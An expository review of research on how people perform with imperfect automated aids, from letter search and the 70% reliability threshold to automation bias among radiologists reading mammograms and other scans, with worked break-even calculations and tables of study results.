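In the letter search by Moher and colleagues, the more reliable circle had to be right on about 45% of trials with a target for people to find as many targets with it as without it. This is the value of v at which the average hit rate with the circle, v × 0.89 + (1 − v) × 0.42, equals the unaided rate of 0.63. The circle was right on 75% of those trials, so it was well worth having.

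For the arrow in the toy-block search by Warden and colleagues, the same calculation gives a break-even reliability of 68%, and the arrow was right on 83% of trials. The 68% is probably too high, because unaided accuracy is a poor baseline for the error trials. With the fairer estimate of a 30-point loss, the break-even reliability falls to 56%.

The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. In the mammogram experiments by Kunar's group, the results for cancers among several kinds of mass give a break-even reliability of 72% when half the images contained a mass, and only 21% when 2% did. Unaided people found fewer cancers when they were rare, so a correct box helped more. These break-even points count only hits. Wrong boxes also caused many false alarms, so the true break-even points are higher.

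Correct cues help more on crowded displays, which lowers the break-even reliability, but any increase in the harm from wrong cues raises it. The break-even reliability rises with set size only if that harm grows by a larger proportion than the benefit of correct cues, and no experiment has shown that it does.

These calculations assume that people use the cue in the same way however often it is right, but Moher's other group, whose cue was right 25% of the time, used it differently. If they had treated it like the 75% cue, they would have found 0.25 × 89 + 0.75 × 42, or about 54% of the targets. They found 67%, slightly more than the unaided group, because they kept searching after a wrong circle. With this group's gains and losses, the break-even reliability is about 5%, which is lower than the 8% expected from circling a letter at random. A cue might therefore never do harm on average to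 people who adapt this well.

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) found the same kind of adaptation in a meta-analysis of studies in which people could check an aid's output. The more often an aid's alarms were correct, the more often people acted on them without checking, and they responded similarly to how often the aid was correct when it stayed silent. In one of Schuler's own experiments, people looked for threats in images while doing a tracking task. They accepted some loss of accuracy on the images so they could give more attention to the tracking. That trade can be sensible, but it would look like over-reliance to someone who examined only the image results.

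However, people take time to adapt when a cue becomes less reliable. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the advice was good on 80% of the first 20 trials but only 20% of the last 10. The share of good final choices fell from 70% just before the change to 21% in the five trials after it, then rose to 33% in the last five. The choices people made before seeing the advice hardly changed, so they had not become worse at chess. Only 8% of those included in the recovery analysis got back to nine tenths of their earlier performance. Following the advice had served people well, but it became a mistake when the advice changed, and most did not unlearn the habit within ten trials.

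### The 70% threshold

The best-known estimate of a break-even point comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 combined 16 studies of imperfect automation. They concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to hurt performance than to help. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at this figure and then try to improve on it.

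Wickens and Dixon analyzed 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid. They generally scored a comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise. They gave a few scores of 2 or −2 where a study had tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

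Scores like these ignore the size of an effect, and statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants. Rein's group instead measured the difference in performance in standard deviations, for 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%.

Even that interval may overstate what is known. Only 2 of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks in which people flew a simulated aircraft while the aid helped with something else. Without these two studies, the line would have no crossing point.

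The aid was beneficial in all the visual search studies in the analysis, including simulated baggage screening with an aid that was right 78% of the time. These studies also included Galster's first experiment, where the aid was right 67% of the time and people did about three standard deviations better with the cue than without it. So the cue clearly helped overall, despite whatever harm wrong cues did on the more crowded displays.

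The 70% threshold is also hard to apply to a location cue. Wickens and Dixon calculated reliability from all the aid's decisions, including those in which it correctly gave no alert. And as with Galster's aids, a cue that marks one of many items is much more informative than yes-or-no advice of the same reliability.

Rein's group faced the counting problem when they asked whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on air traffic controllers' radar displays. It passed the 65% mark only when they gave it credit for the pairs of aircraft it had rightly ignored.

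Some evidence suggests that people follow aids they would do better to ignore. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites Wickens and Dixon, among others, for the claim that people may keep depending on an aid after its reliability has dropped below roughly 75%, even when their performance suffers. In Galster's third experiment, people also did worse with chance-level advice than with no advice. Following such advice is a clearer mistake than following a cue that is usually right.

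### When to stop looking after a wrong cue

The losses in Moher's experiment came mainly from people who rejected the circled letter and then gave up too soon to find the T elsewhere. Whether stopping then was a mistake depends first on the probability that another letter was a T, which we can calculate with Bayes' rule.

As the trial counts showed, the chance that a T is present falls from 33% to 20% when a person rejects the reliable circle and rises to 43% when she rejects the poor one. The odds after a rejection are the initial odds of 1 to 2, multiplied by the share of trials with a T on which the circle is misplaced and divided by the share of trials without a T on which a circle appears. The ratio of these two shares is 25/50 for the reliable cue and 75/50 for the poor one.

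More generally, a wrong cue is a reason to search less only if the aid marks a distractor more often when there is no target than when there is one. Suppose the reliable cue had appeared on only 10% of the trials without a T. Rejecting a circle would then multiply the odds that a T was present by 25/10, bringing them to 5 to 4, or a 56% chance. The cue would still be right on 75% of trials with a target, but a wrong circle would be a reason to search *harder*. People therefore need to know how often an aid marks something on a display with no target, as well as how often it finds the target.

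The fall in the chance of a T from 33% to 20% is not in itself a reason to stop halfway through the display. If a searcher recognised every T at a glance and never looked at the same letter twice, the chance that the next letter was the T would rise slightly, from 1.8% for the first of the 11 remaining letters to 2.2% for the last, so a search worth starting would be worth finishing. Stopping partway makes more sense for real people, who overlook targets and lose track of where they have looked, so that each further look becomes less likely to find the T.

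After a wrong circle, people with the reliable cue gave up 1.17 seconds sooner than unaided people on each of 100 trials without a T, which saved them about two minutes. They also missed about 5 more of the 25 Ts outside the circle. By a rough estimate, they saved a little over 20 seconds for each additional T they missed. For comparison, unaided people found 63 Ts in about 21 minutes of searching, or one every 20 seconds, assuming that they gave up on a missed T after about as long as on a trial without one.

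On these figures, the searching that people skipped would have been about as productive as unaided searching was on average. People weren't told how much finding a T was worth, and they got no feedback on what they had missed. Anyone who thought a T was worth a minute of searching should have kept looking. Otherwise, quitting early is better described as trading accuracy for time than as a mistake, though the same trade would be indefensible in a search for tumours.

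### People also use good aids too little

Research on simpler decisions mostly finds that people don't follow cues readily enough. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people speckled images and asked whether each had more orange or more blue dots. The difference was small, since each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared, and people knew it was right 93% of the time.

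The aid raised people's accuracy on the images from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have done even better by copying it every time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with what those people could have achieved using various strategies. The table shows the difference in d′ across three experiments, each with about 40 people. A positive number means the strategy would have produced a higher d′ than the participants achieved.

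| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | Difference in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement with the aid at random | −0.31 to −0.23 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93% of trials and herself on the rest | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| Best decides | Always copies the aid, if it is better than she is | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Optimal criterion | Adjusts her own criterion by the right amount after each answer from the aid | 0.65 to 0.75 |
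| Optimal weighting | Averages her evidence with the aid's, giving more weight to the better source | 0.97 to 1.06 |

The ideal strategies beat the aid because a person and an aid that make independent errors can be more accurate together than either is alone. With optimal weighting, their combined d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. The aid's d′ was 3, so a person with a d′ of 2 could reach 3.6 with its help. Reaching that level requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is. The aid showed this in two of the experiments, but people performed no better than in the experiment where it gave only a colour. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

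People came closest to probability matching, but they were probably not following the aid at random, because their criterion did not shift the way that strategy predicts. Ideally, after the aid indicates "orange", someone with a d′ of 2 would lower her criterion for saying "orange" by ln(0.93/0.07)/2, or about 1.3, and after "blue" she would raise it by the same amount. Bartlett and McCarley estimate that people shifted theirs about half that far. The estimates are rough, because the aid was wrong only about seven times for each person. But Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier studies with the same result, including one by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which an aid helped people tell friendly soldiers from enemies.

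Researchers have since found similar inefficiency in other tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the finding in a search for targets. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people judging whether two faces matched performed closest to the least efficient strategies tested. According to *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people also work much less efficiently with an aid than with another person.

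Aids can also slow people down. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett found that aids improved people's sensitivity in a speeded task but slowed their responses, making them less efficient than without help on a measure that includes speed.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people were close to the ideal when the aid was barely better than chance and fell further short of it as the aid improved. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that tested aids with reliabilities of 60%, 85% and 96%, offers an explanation. People who give every aid too little weight are close to the ideal with a nearly useless aid, because the ideal response is to ignore it. People still performed better with the good aids, but they gained less from them than they could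 have.

### Over-following and under-using at once

Someone who gives an aid too little weight can still do much worse when the aid is wrong than they would without it. The next table shows why, assuming a person with a d′ of 2, a task with two equally likely answers and an aid that is right 93% of the time, roughly as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments.

| | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Correct overall |
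|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Shifts her criterion half as far as she should | 95% | 64% | 93% |
| Shifts it the ideal distance | 99% | 38% | 95% |
| Always copies the aid | 100% | 0% | 93% |

When the aid is wrong, a person who makes half the ideal shift does 20 points worse than she would unaided. A researcher looking only at those trials might call her over-reliant and tell her to trust the aid less, which would make her worse overall. If she learned to use the aid perfectly, her loss on those trials would grow to 46 points.

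Over 1,000 trials, the half-shifter makes about 46 errors by rejecting correct answers from the aid and 25 by accepting wrong ones. The ideal user makes about 10 errors of the first kind and 43 of the second. Most of the half-shifter's errors come from trusting the aid too little, but these are spread over the 930 trials in which the aid is right. The errors from trusting it too much are much easier to notice because they all fall in the 70 trials in which it is wrong.

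Real participants did somewhat worse than the half-shifter, averaging about 90%. They may have weighed the aid inconsistently, following it on some trials and ignoring it on others.

In the art experiment that Liu reanalysed, people both rejected good advice and followed bad advice, apparently with little ability to tell the two apart. The 244 participants each made 24 judgements about art, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer, which was wrong on 5 of them. They corrected a wrong first answer only 31% of the time when the AI was right, and abandoned a right one 33% of the time when the AI was wrong.

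In that situation, whatever protects people from bad advice also makes them benefit less from good advice. Liu found that people who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was stronger, at −0.61, among those whose accuracy dropped least when they saw wrong advice. This is partly a result of how the measures are defined, because someone who never changes an answer can be neither misled nor corrected. The correlations were weaker in a similar experiment on dermatology, so the trade-off varies in strength, and people can avoid it if they can recognise bad advice.

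However, it is hard to help people recognise bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17 points when the AI's suggestions were right and did not change significantly when the AI was wrong, so the gain came almost entirely from people adopting correct suggestions rather than catching errors.

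A location cue should make errors easier to catch. In the dot task, people could check the aid only by repeating the same uncertain judgement, so the ideal was to defer to it most of the time. In Moher's letter search, one look was usually enough to reject a circled L, and the most accurate strategy was to check the circle and then search as if it weren't there. If people had found 89% of the circled Ts and the usual 63% of the others, they would have found 82.5% overall instead of 78%. They used the cue well when it was right, but lost about 5 percentage points by letting it shorten the rest of the search. The two lines of research are compatible because people can give too little weight to an answer they cannot check and still search too little after checking and rejecting a cue.

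### When the average is the wrong yardstick

Break-even reliability gives all targets equal weight. That is reasonable if the cue's errors fall on targets at random, but they may not. A detector trained on familiar weapons will tend to miss unfamiliar ones, and an enemy may disguise the most dangerous targets.

The formula can account for this. If missing a target that the cue fails to mark is w times as bad as missing one it marks, the break-even reliability becomes wC/(B + wC). With Moher's figures and a w of 10, it rises from 45% to 89%, so the 75% cue would do more harm than good even though it raised the overall hit rate by 15 points.

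The average barely reflects some losses, such as when cognitive tunnelling makes people overlook more important targets that the aid does not mark. If such a target appears once in a thousand searches, missing it every time would barely lower the overall hit rate. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, the relevant comparison is the hit rate for those targets with and without the aid.

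## Do trained professionals show the same loss?

Trained professionals can also do worse with a wrong aid than with no aid. In a 2026 experiment, ten experienced breast screening readers found a median of 71% of a set of cancers on their own, but only 39% of the same cancers with software that had failed to mark them. They did much better when the software marked something harmless. In a large Swedish screening trial, readers with an aid still found more cancers overall.

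Most of the evidence comes from mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Rieger's group had novices search luggage images, so we can't infer from the results how working airport screeners respond to a wrong aid. Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers, who detected a conflict better alone than with an imperfect detector.

### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first judged 60 mammograms without help while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial program from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The readers saw every mark that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately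 included many cases that the software got wrong.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with cancer | 26 | 14 |
| Normal mammograms | 6 | 14 |

On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%, or from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. This 32-point loss is larger than the 21-point loss in Moher's letter search.

The readers' rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell much less than their hit rate. On these cancers, it fell by about 6%, from 0.47 per second without the software to 0.44 with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as concluding that readers missed cancers because they searched less. But if the chance of finding a cancer were proportional to the number of fixations, 6% fewer would lower the hit rate only from 71% to about 67%. Readers must also have spent less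 time on these cases, looked in less useful places, or looked at cancers and let them pass.

### Fewer false alarms after false marks

Readers recalled fewer women for further tests on the 14 normal mammograms that the software had marked, whereas simple over-reliance should have made them recall more. Median *specificity*, the share of normal cases that a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%.

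The software's scores may explain part of this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, shows one of the normal cases. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone. When the software added three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two readers marked anything. A score of 35 is low, and it may have reassured a reader who was already worried about that spot.

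Trust in the unmarked areas could also produce both results. An experienced reader may easily reject a harmless spot that the software marked, then take the lack of marks elsewhere in the breast as a sign that nothing else is wrong. She would raise fewer false alarms of her own on normal mammograms and miss more cancers that the software had not marked. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results better than the idea that readers simply believed the marks.

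A general reluctance to recall women in the second round would have similar effects. If we treat the 28 cases on which the software was wrong as one set, and the medians as ordinary rates, the criterion moves from −0.68 to 0. With d′ unchanged, that shift would lower the hit rate from 71% to about 45%. On this rough estimate, about four fifths of the lost hits come from readers becoming less willing to recall anyone, and the rest from their being less able to tell these cancers from these normal cases.

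The software could have caused that reluctance, but so could the order of the rounds, because every reader worked unaided first. Practice and memory would normally improve performance in the second round, so they don't easily explain a large fall in hits, though they could explain some of the rise in specificity. If half the readers had started with the software, the researchers could have separated its effect from that of the order.

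The choice of cases also limits how well the result applies to a clinic. The software missed 35% of the cancers and marked 70% of the normal cases, so it was far less informative than readers could reasonably expect from a commercial product. Readers who noticed this might have trusted it less than usual. If so, the experiment understates the loss on a typical cancer that software misses. It certainly overstates how often such losses occur. If software missed 15% of cancers and readers' hit rate on those fell by 32 percentage points, their overall hit rate would fall by 4.8 points. A gain of 5.6 points on the cancers the software marked would offset that.

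The readers also had little experience reading with AI, and the experiment tested only one company's program. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers are enough to show that a serious loss can occur, but too few to estimate how large it usually is.

### The same loss with older software

A similar result appeared more than twenty years earlier. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 professional readers decide whether to recall each of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The readers could see the output of detection software, which was wrong for half of the cancers. The results were unexpected, so the researchers gave the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the software.

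The readers with the software had a lower average hit rate than those without it, and the difference was greatest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Because this experiment compared different people, one group may have been more skilled. Taib's experiment tested the same people under both conditions, but always in the same order. Each design avoids the other's main weakness, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

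When the aid misses a cancer, it may leave the mammogram unmarked or put marks in the wrong place. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) explain in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* that Alberdi's group included failures with misplaced marks. A mark elsewhere may draw attention away from the cancer, while a mammogram with no marks may suggest there is little to look for. In Kunar's experiments with untrained people, missing marks appeared to do more harm than misplaced ones.

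Another experiment with older software shows why an unaided baseline is important. Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reports that doctors found 82.7% of the cancers the software marked when they worked without it and 83.1% when they used it. Of the cancers the software did not mark, they found 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. With the software, the hit rate was therefore 53 points lower for unmarked cancers than for marked ones. But the gap was already 45 points without the software, because the cancers it missed were also harder for people to find. The missing marks themselves lowered the hit rate for unmarked cancers by about 7 points.

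With those figures, the software would have to mark 95% of cancers for readers to find as many with it as without it, because they gained almost nothing when it was right. Software that mostly marks what a professional would have found anyway can do more harm than good even if it is quite accurate.

An average effect of zero can also hide such losses. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without detection software. The standard analysis had found no net effect on detection. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Alberdi's group found both gains and losses in these data, depending on the reader's hit rate and the difficulty of the case.

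### Wrong categories

Some aids classify an image by how suspicious it is instead of marking a place on it. A wrong classification is harder to catch than a wrong mark because the user has to repeat the same uncertain judgement to check it, as in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task.

The best-known experiment on wrong categories produced alarming figures. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that readers put in the right category:

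| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, as in Galster's first experiment. The fall to 20% among inexperienced readers is hard to explain unless wrong suggestions did some harm, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

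A more recent study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, measured the harm more directly. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers moved 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, readers who saw a wrong recommendation before making up their minds followed it 36% of the time. When they recorded their own answer first, they still abandoned a correct answer for the software's wrong one in 34% of cases. Those changes are clear losses, because the readers had already answered correctly.

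The least experienced readers followed the software 42% of the time and the most experienced 30%, but each group had only two readers. The software was also wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic.

In fetal ultrasound, readers followed most of the software's errors even though it helped them greatly overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) had 13 American physicians look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 still images, with and without a program from Sonio, a company that employs some of the researchers. With the program, the hit rate rose from 54% to 88.5% and specificity from 81% to 88%, while average time per image fell from 40 seconds to 23.

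When the program missed an abnormality, readers agreed with it 70% of the time. When it raised a false alarm, they agreed 76% of the time. To measure the harm, we would need to know how the same readers judged those images without the program. Unaided, they missed 46% of all abnormalities, and they may have missed more of the difficult ones that the program missed, so they could have made many of the same errors anyway. This is a less likely explanation for the false alarms, because unaided readers raised them on only about 19% of normal images, though the images on which the program raised them were probably harder than average.

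Some of the readers did not mainly work with fetal ultrasound, and all of them judged isolated images, whereas a sonographer can move the probe and look again from another angle. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, found no experiment that gave sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

A wrong estimate can also affect how doctors manage a patient, even when they classify the case correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which wrong AI estimates of cancer risk worsened radiology trainees' decisions about treatment and follow-up, but did not significantly reduce their accuracy in choosing a BI-RADS category. In 19% of the cases where trainees chose the right category, they still changed the patient's management to follow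 the wrong estimate.

### Wrong marks on harmless things

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall, and other features of the blood vessels can look like one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software that marked such look-alikes would mislead nine radiologists. The radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans had a false mark. In each session, they used the software for one set of scans but not the other, which avoids the fixed order in Taib's experiment.

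The table shows results without the software, then with it. The first two rows cover places the software marked falsely, with 30 readings per group.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that there is no aneurysm | 63% → 23% | 60% → 47% | 63% → 63% |
| Recommended a follow-up MRI scan | 9 → 21 readings | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Hit rate for real aneurysms | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
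| Specificity | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Average reading time | 228 → 164 seconds | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

False marks had a clear effect only on the inexperienced readers, trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology. They also gained the most from the software, missing almost a third of the aneurysms without it and none with it. Each group had only three people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the other groups.

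Even a reader who recognises a false mark may not feel free to ignore it. Two of the radiologists said they would follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, so a false mark could lead to an unnecessary scan without misleading the doctor.

Professionals may also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. They saw boxes drawn by a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial program, and knew which it was in half of the cases. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the program.

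This came mainly from the program's false alarms. Those may have been more obvious than human ones, because the program sometimes boxed normal tissue or large calcium deposits that are usually harmless. Second readers rejected 63% of the boxes around large harmless deposits but only 21% of those around benign masses, which look more like cancer. The analysis accounted for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

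Second readers corrected the first reader more often when they knew who or what the first reader was (19% of cases) than when they didn't (14%). But in an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Second readers were not especially good at finding what the first reader had missed. Across both kinds of first reader, they overturned 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and caught 20 of 52 misses (38%), a difference that chance could explain. Their extra scepticism did not make up for the program's additional false alarms. The final decision was correct in 81% of cases when the program read first and 85% when a radiologist did.

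### Looking at less of the breast

With a good aid, professionals can examine less of an image and still get better results. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%. They looked at the region of a cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their total reading time was about the same.

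The radiologists' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This measure is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. The hit rate also rose, from 81.7% to 87.2%, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) quotes Gommers as saying that the marks worked like visual cues and that low scores probably reassured readers.

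Gommers's results average over right and wrong marks, so they don't contradict Taib's. Looking less at unmarked tissue saves effort when the marks are right but could mean missing a cancer when they are wrong. Gommers also warned that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers or unnecessary recalls.

Marking suspicious places on an image doesn't always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists found lesions sooner when chest X-rays had boxes around these places, but they took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

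### Results from screening programmes

A reading experiment with many planted errors can show that harm is possible, but only real screening can show whether the harm outweighs the benefit. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists viewed each examination without the software's marks first, then with them.

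Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. To check whether more cancers were also being missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The hit rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

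These results are compatible with a large loss on the cancers that software misses. If we assume again that software marks 85% of cancers and that readers lose 32 points on the rest, a gain of about 13.5 points on the marked cancers would still raise the overall hit rate by 6.7 points, as in the trial. MASAI therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked well, including the use of software to select which examinations got a second reader. It does not show that missing marks were harmless, or that another program used in another way would do as well.

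Another Swedish trial suggests that radiologists in routine work often disregard software. ScreenTrustCAD used a program as an independent third reader for about 55,000 women. According to DOTmed, a news site for the medical industry, radiologists recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the program alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Yet the program identified cancer at a higher rate. The researchers suggest in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* that this behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening.

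Results from American clinics are mixed. According to AuntMinnie, researchers led by Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins Medicine reported in March 2026 that cancer detection and recall did not change significantly when one radiologist read each mammogram with AI.

*Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study by the company DeepHealth in which general radiologists detected 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with the company's system, up from 3.76. Breast specialists showed no significant change. Part of the gain may have come from specialists who took a second look at suspicious cases that the first reader had cleared. The study had no data on interval cancers, so it can't show whether the software made readers more likely to miss cancers that it missed.

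### What expertise protects against

Expertise protects best against errors that a reader can recognise by looking. Someone who has seen thousands of blood vessels can recognise a harmless loop when software marks one, which would explain why false marks did not sway Kim's most experienced readers. Experience also seems to help when the software suggests the wrong category, but much less reliably. In Dratsch's experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

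When the software misses something, it leaves no mark to check, so the reader has to decide how hard to look at the rest of the image. She can know what cancer looks like without knowing how often the software misses it. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many of the unmarked cancers. Many of Kim's readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly every aneurysm and worried little about what it might miss.

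*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* points to a similar difference. When radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from a program's output, they considered its false alarm rate if it had signalled cancer, but not if it had signalled none. Ignoring the rate after a negative result is a fairly small mistake. If the rate rises from 5% to 15%, the odds of cancer after an alarm fall by two-thirds, while the odds after a negative result rise by only about 12%. The miss rate matters far more after a negative result, but it is hard to learn on the job. Follow-up tests usually reveal a false alarm, whereas a cancer that both the reader and the software missed may not appear for a year or more.

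Long experience with a good program can make the problem worse. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a program performing well might overlook a change after a software update. Liu's chess players were slow to adjust when good advice turned bad, although the change came within a single session.

Professionals may also lose skill as they use an aid. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, using a camera to check the bowel for growths called adenomas. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the difference. If the doctors did lose skill, a baseline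 of unaided performance measured after an aid is introduced will be too low, and comparisons with it will understate the aid's harm.

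## Which errors should a designer let the aid make?

An aid for visual search should usually raise some extra false alarms if that lets it miss fewer targets. People can often reject a marked item with one look, but they may have to search the whole display to find a target the aid left unmarked. The number of extra false alarms should be limited, because frequent ones can make people slow to respond to correct alarms too. When targets are rare, most alarms are false even if the aid is accurate.

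Detection software typically scores how suspicious something looks and marks it if the score exceeds a threshold, much as a person sets a criterion. Suppose an aid alarms on 90% of displays with a target and 10% of displays without one, which is a d′ of 2.56. Lowering the threshold might let the same aid catch 97.5% of targets but increase false alarms to 27% of target-free displays, while raising it might reduce false alarms to 2.5% but catch only 73% of targets. A designer can also set two thresholds and have the aid report uncertainty for scores between them, as in Swanson's (2010) *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*. The designer needs a better detector to reduce both kinds of error at once.

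### Silence, false alarms and miscues

An aid can fail in three ways on a search display. It can mark nothing when a target is present, mark a harmless item when there is no target, or mark a harmless item when the target is elsewhere on the display. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call the third error a *miscue* in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*.

Someone who rejects a mark and stops searching misses nothing if the display has no target, but misses a target if the mark was a miscue. When the aid stays silent, there is no mark to check.

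A lower threshold leaves fewer targets unmarked, but when the aid does miss a target, it is more likely to have marked something else. Some silent failures therefore become miscues. This may be an improvement, because missing marks seemed to do more harm than misplaced ones in the mammogram experiments by Kunar's group.

### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the aid signals a target. *Reliance on silence*, which the literature calls "reliance", is not acting when the aid does not signal one.

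Ideally, users would comply with alarms based on how often alarms are correct, and rely on silence based on how often silence is correct. False alarms would then weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance on silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on a target while they watched a gauge. Each of the 80 trials lasted 30 seconds and had a new safe range for the gauge. The students had to press a key if the needle left that range, which happened on half of the trials.

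One group had no aid and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also went off on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The miss-prone aid never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
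|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ for detecting failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
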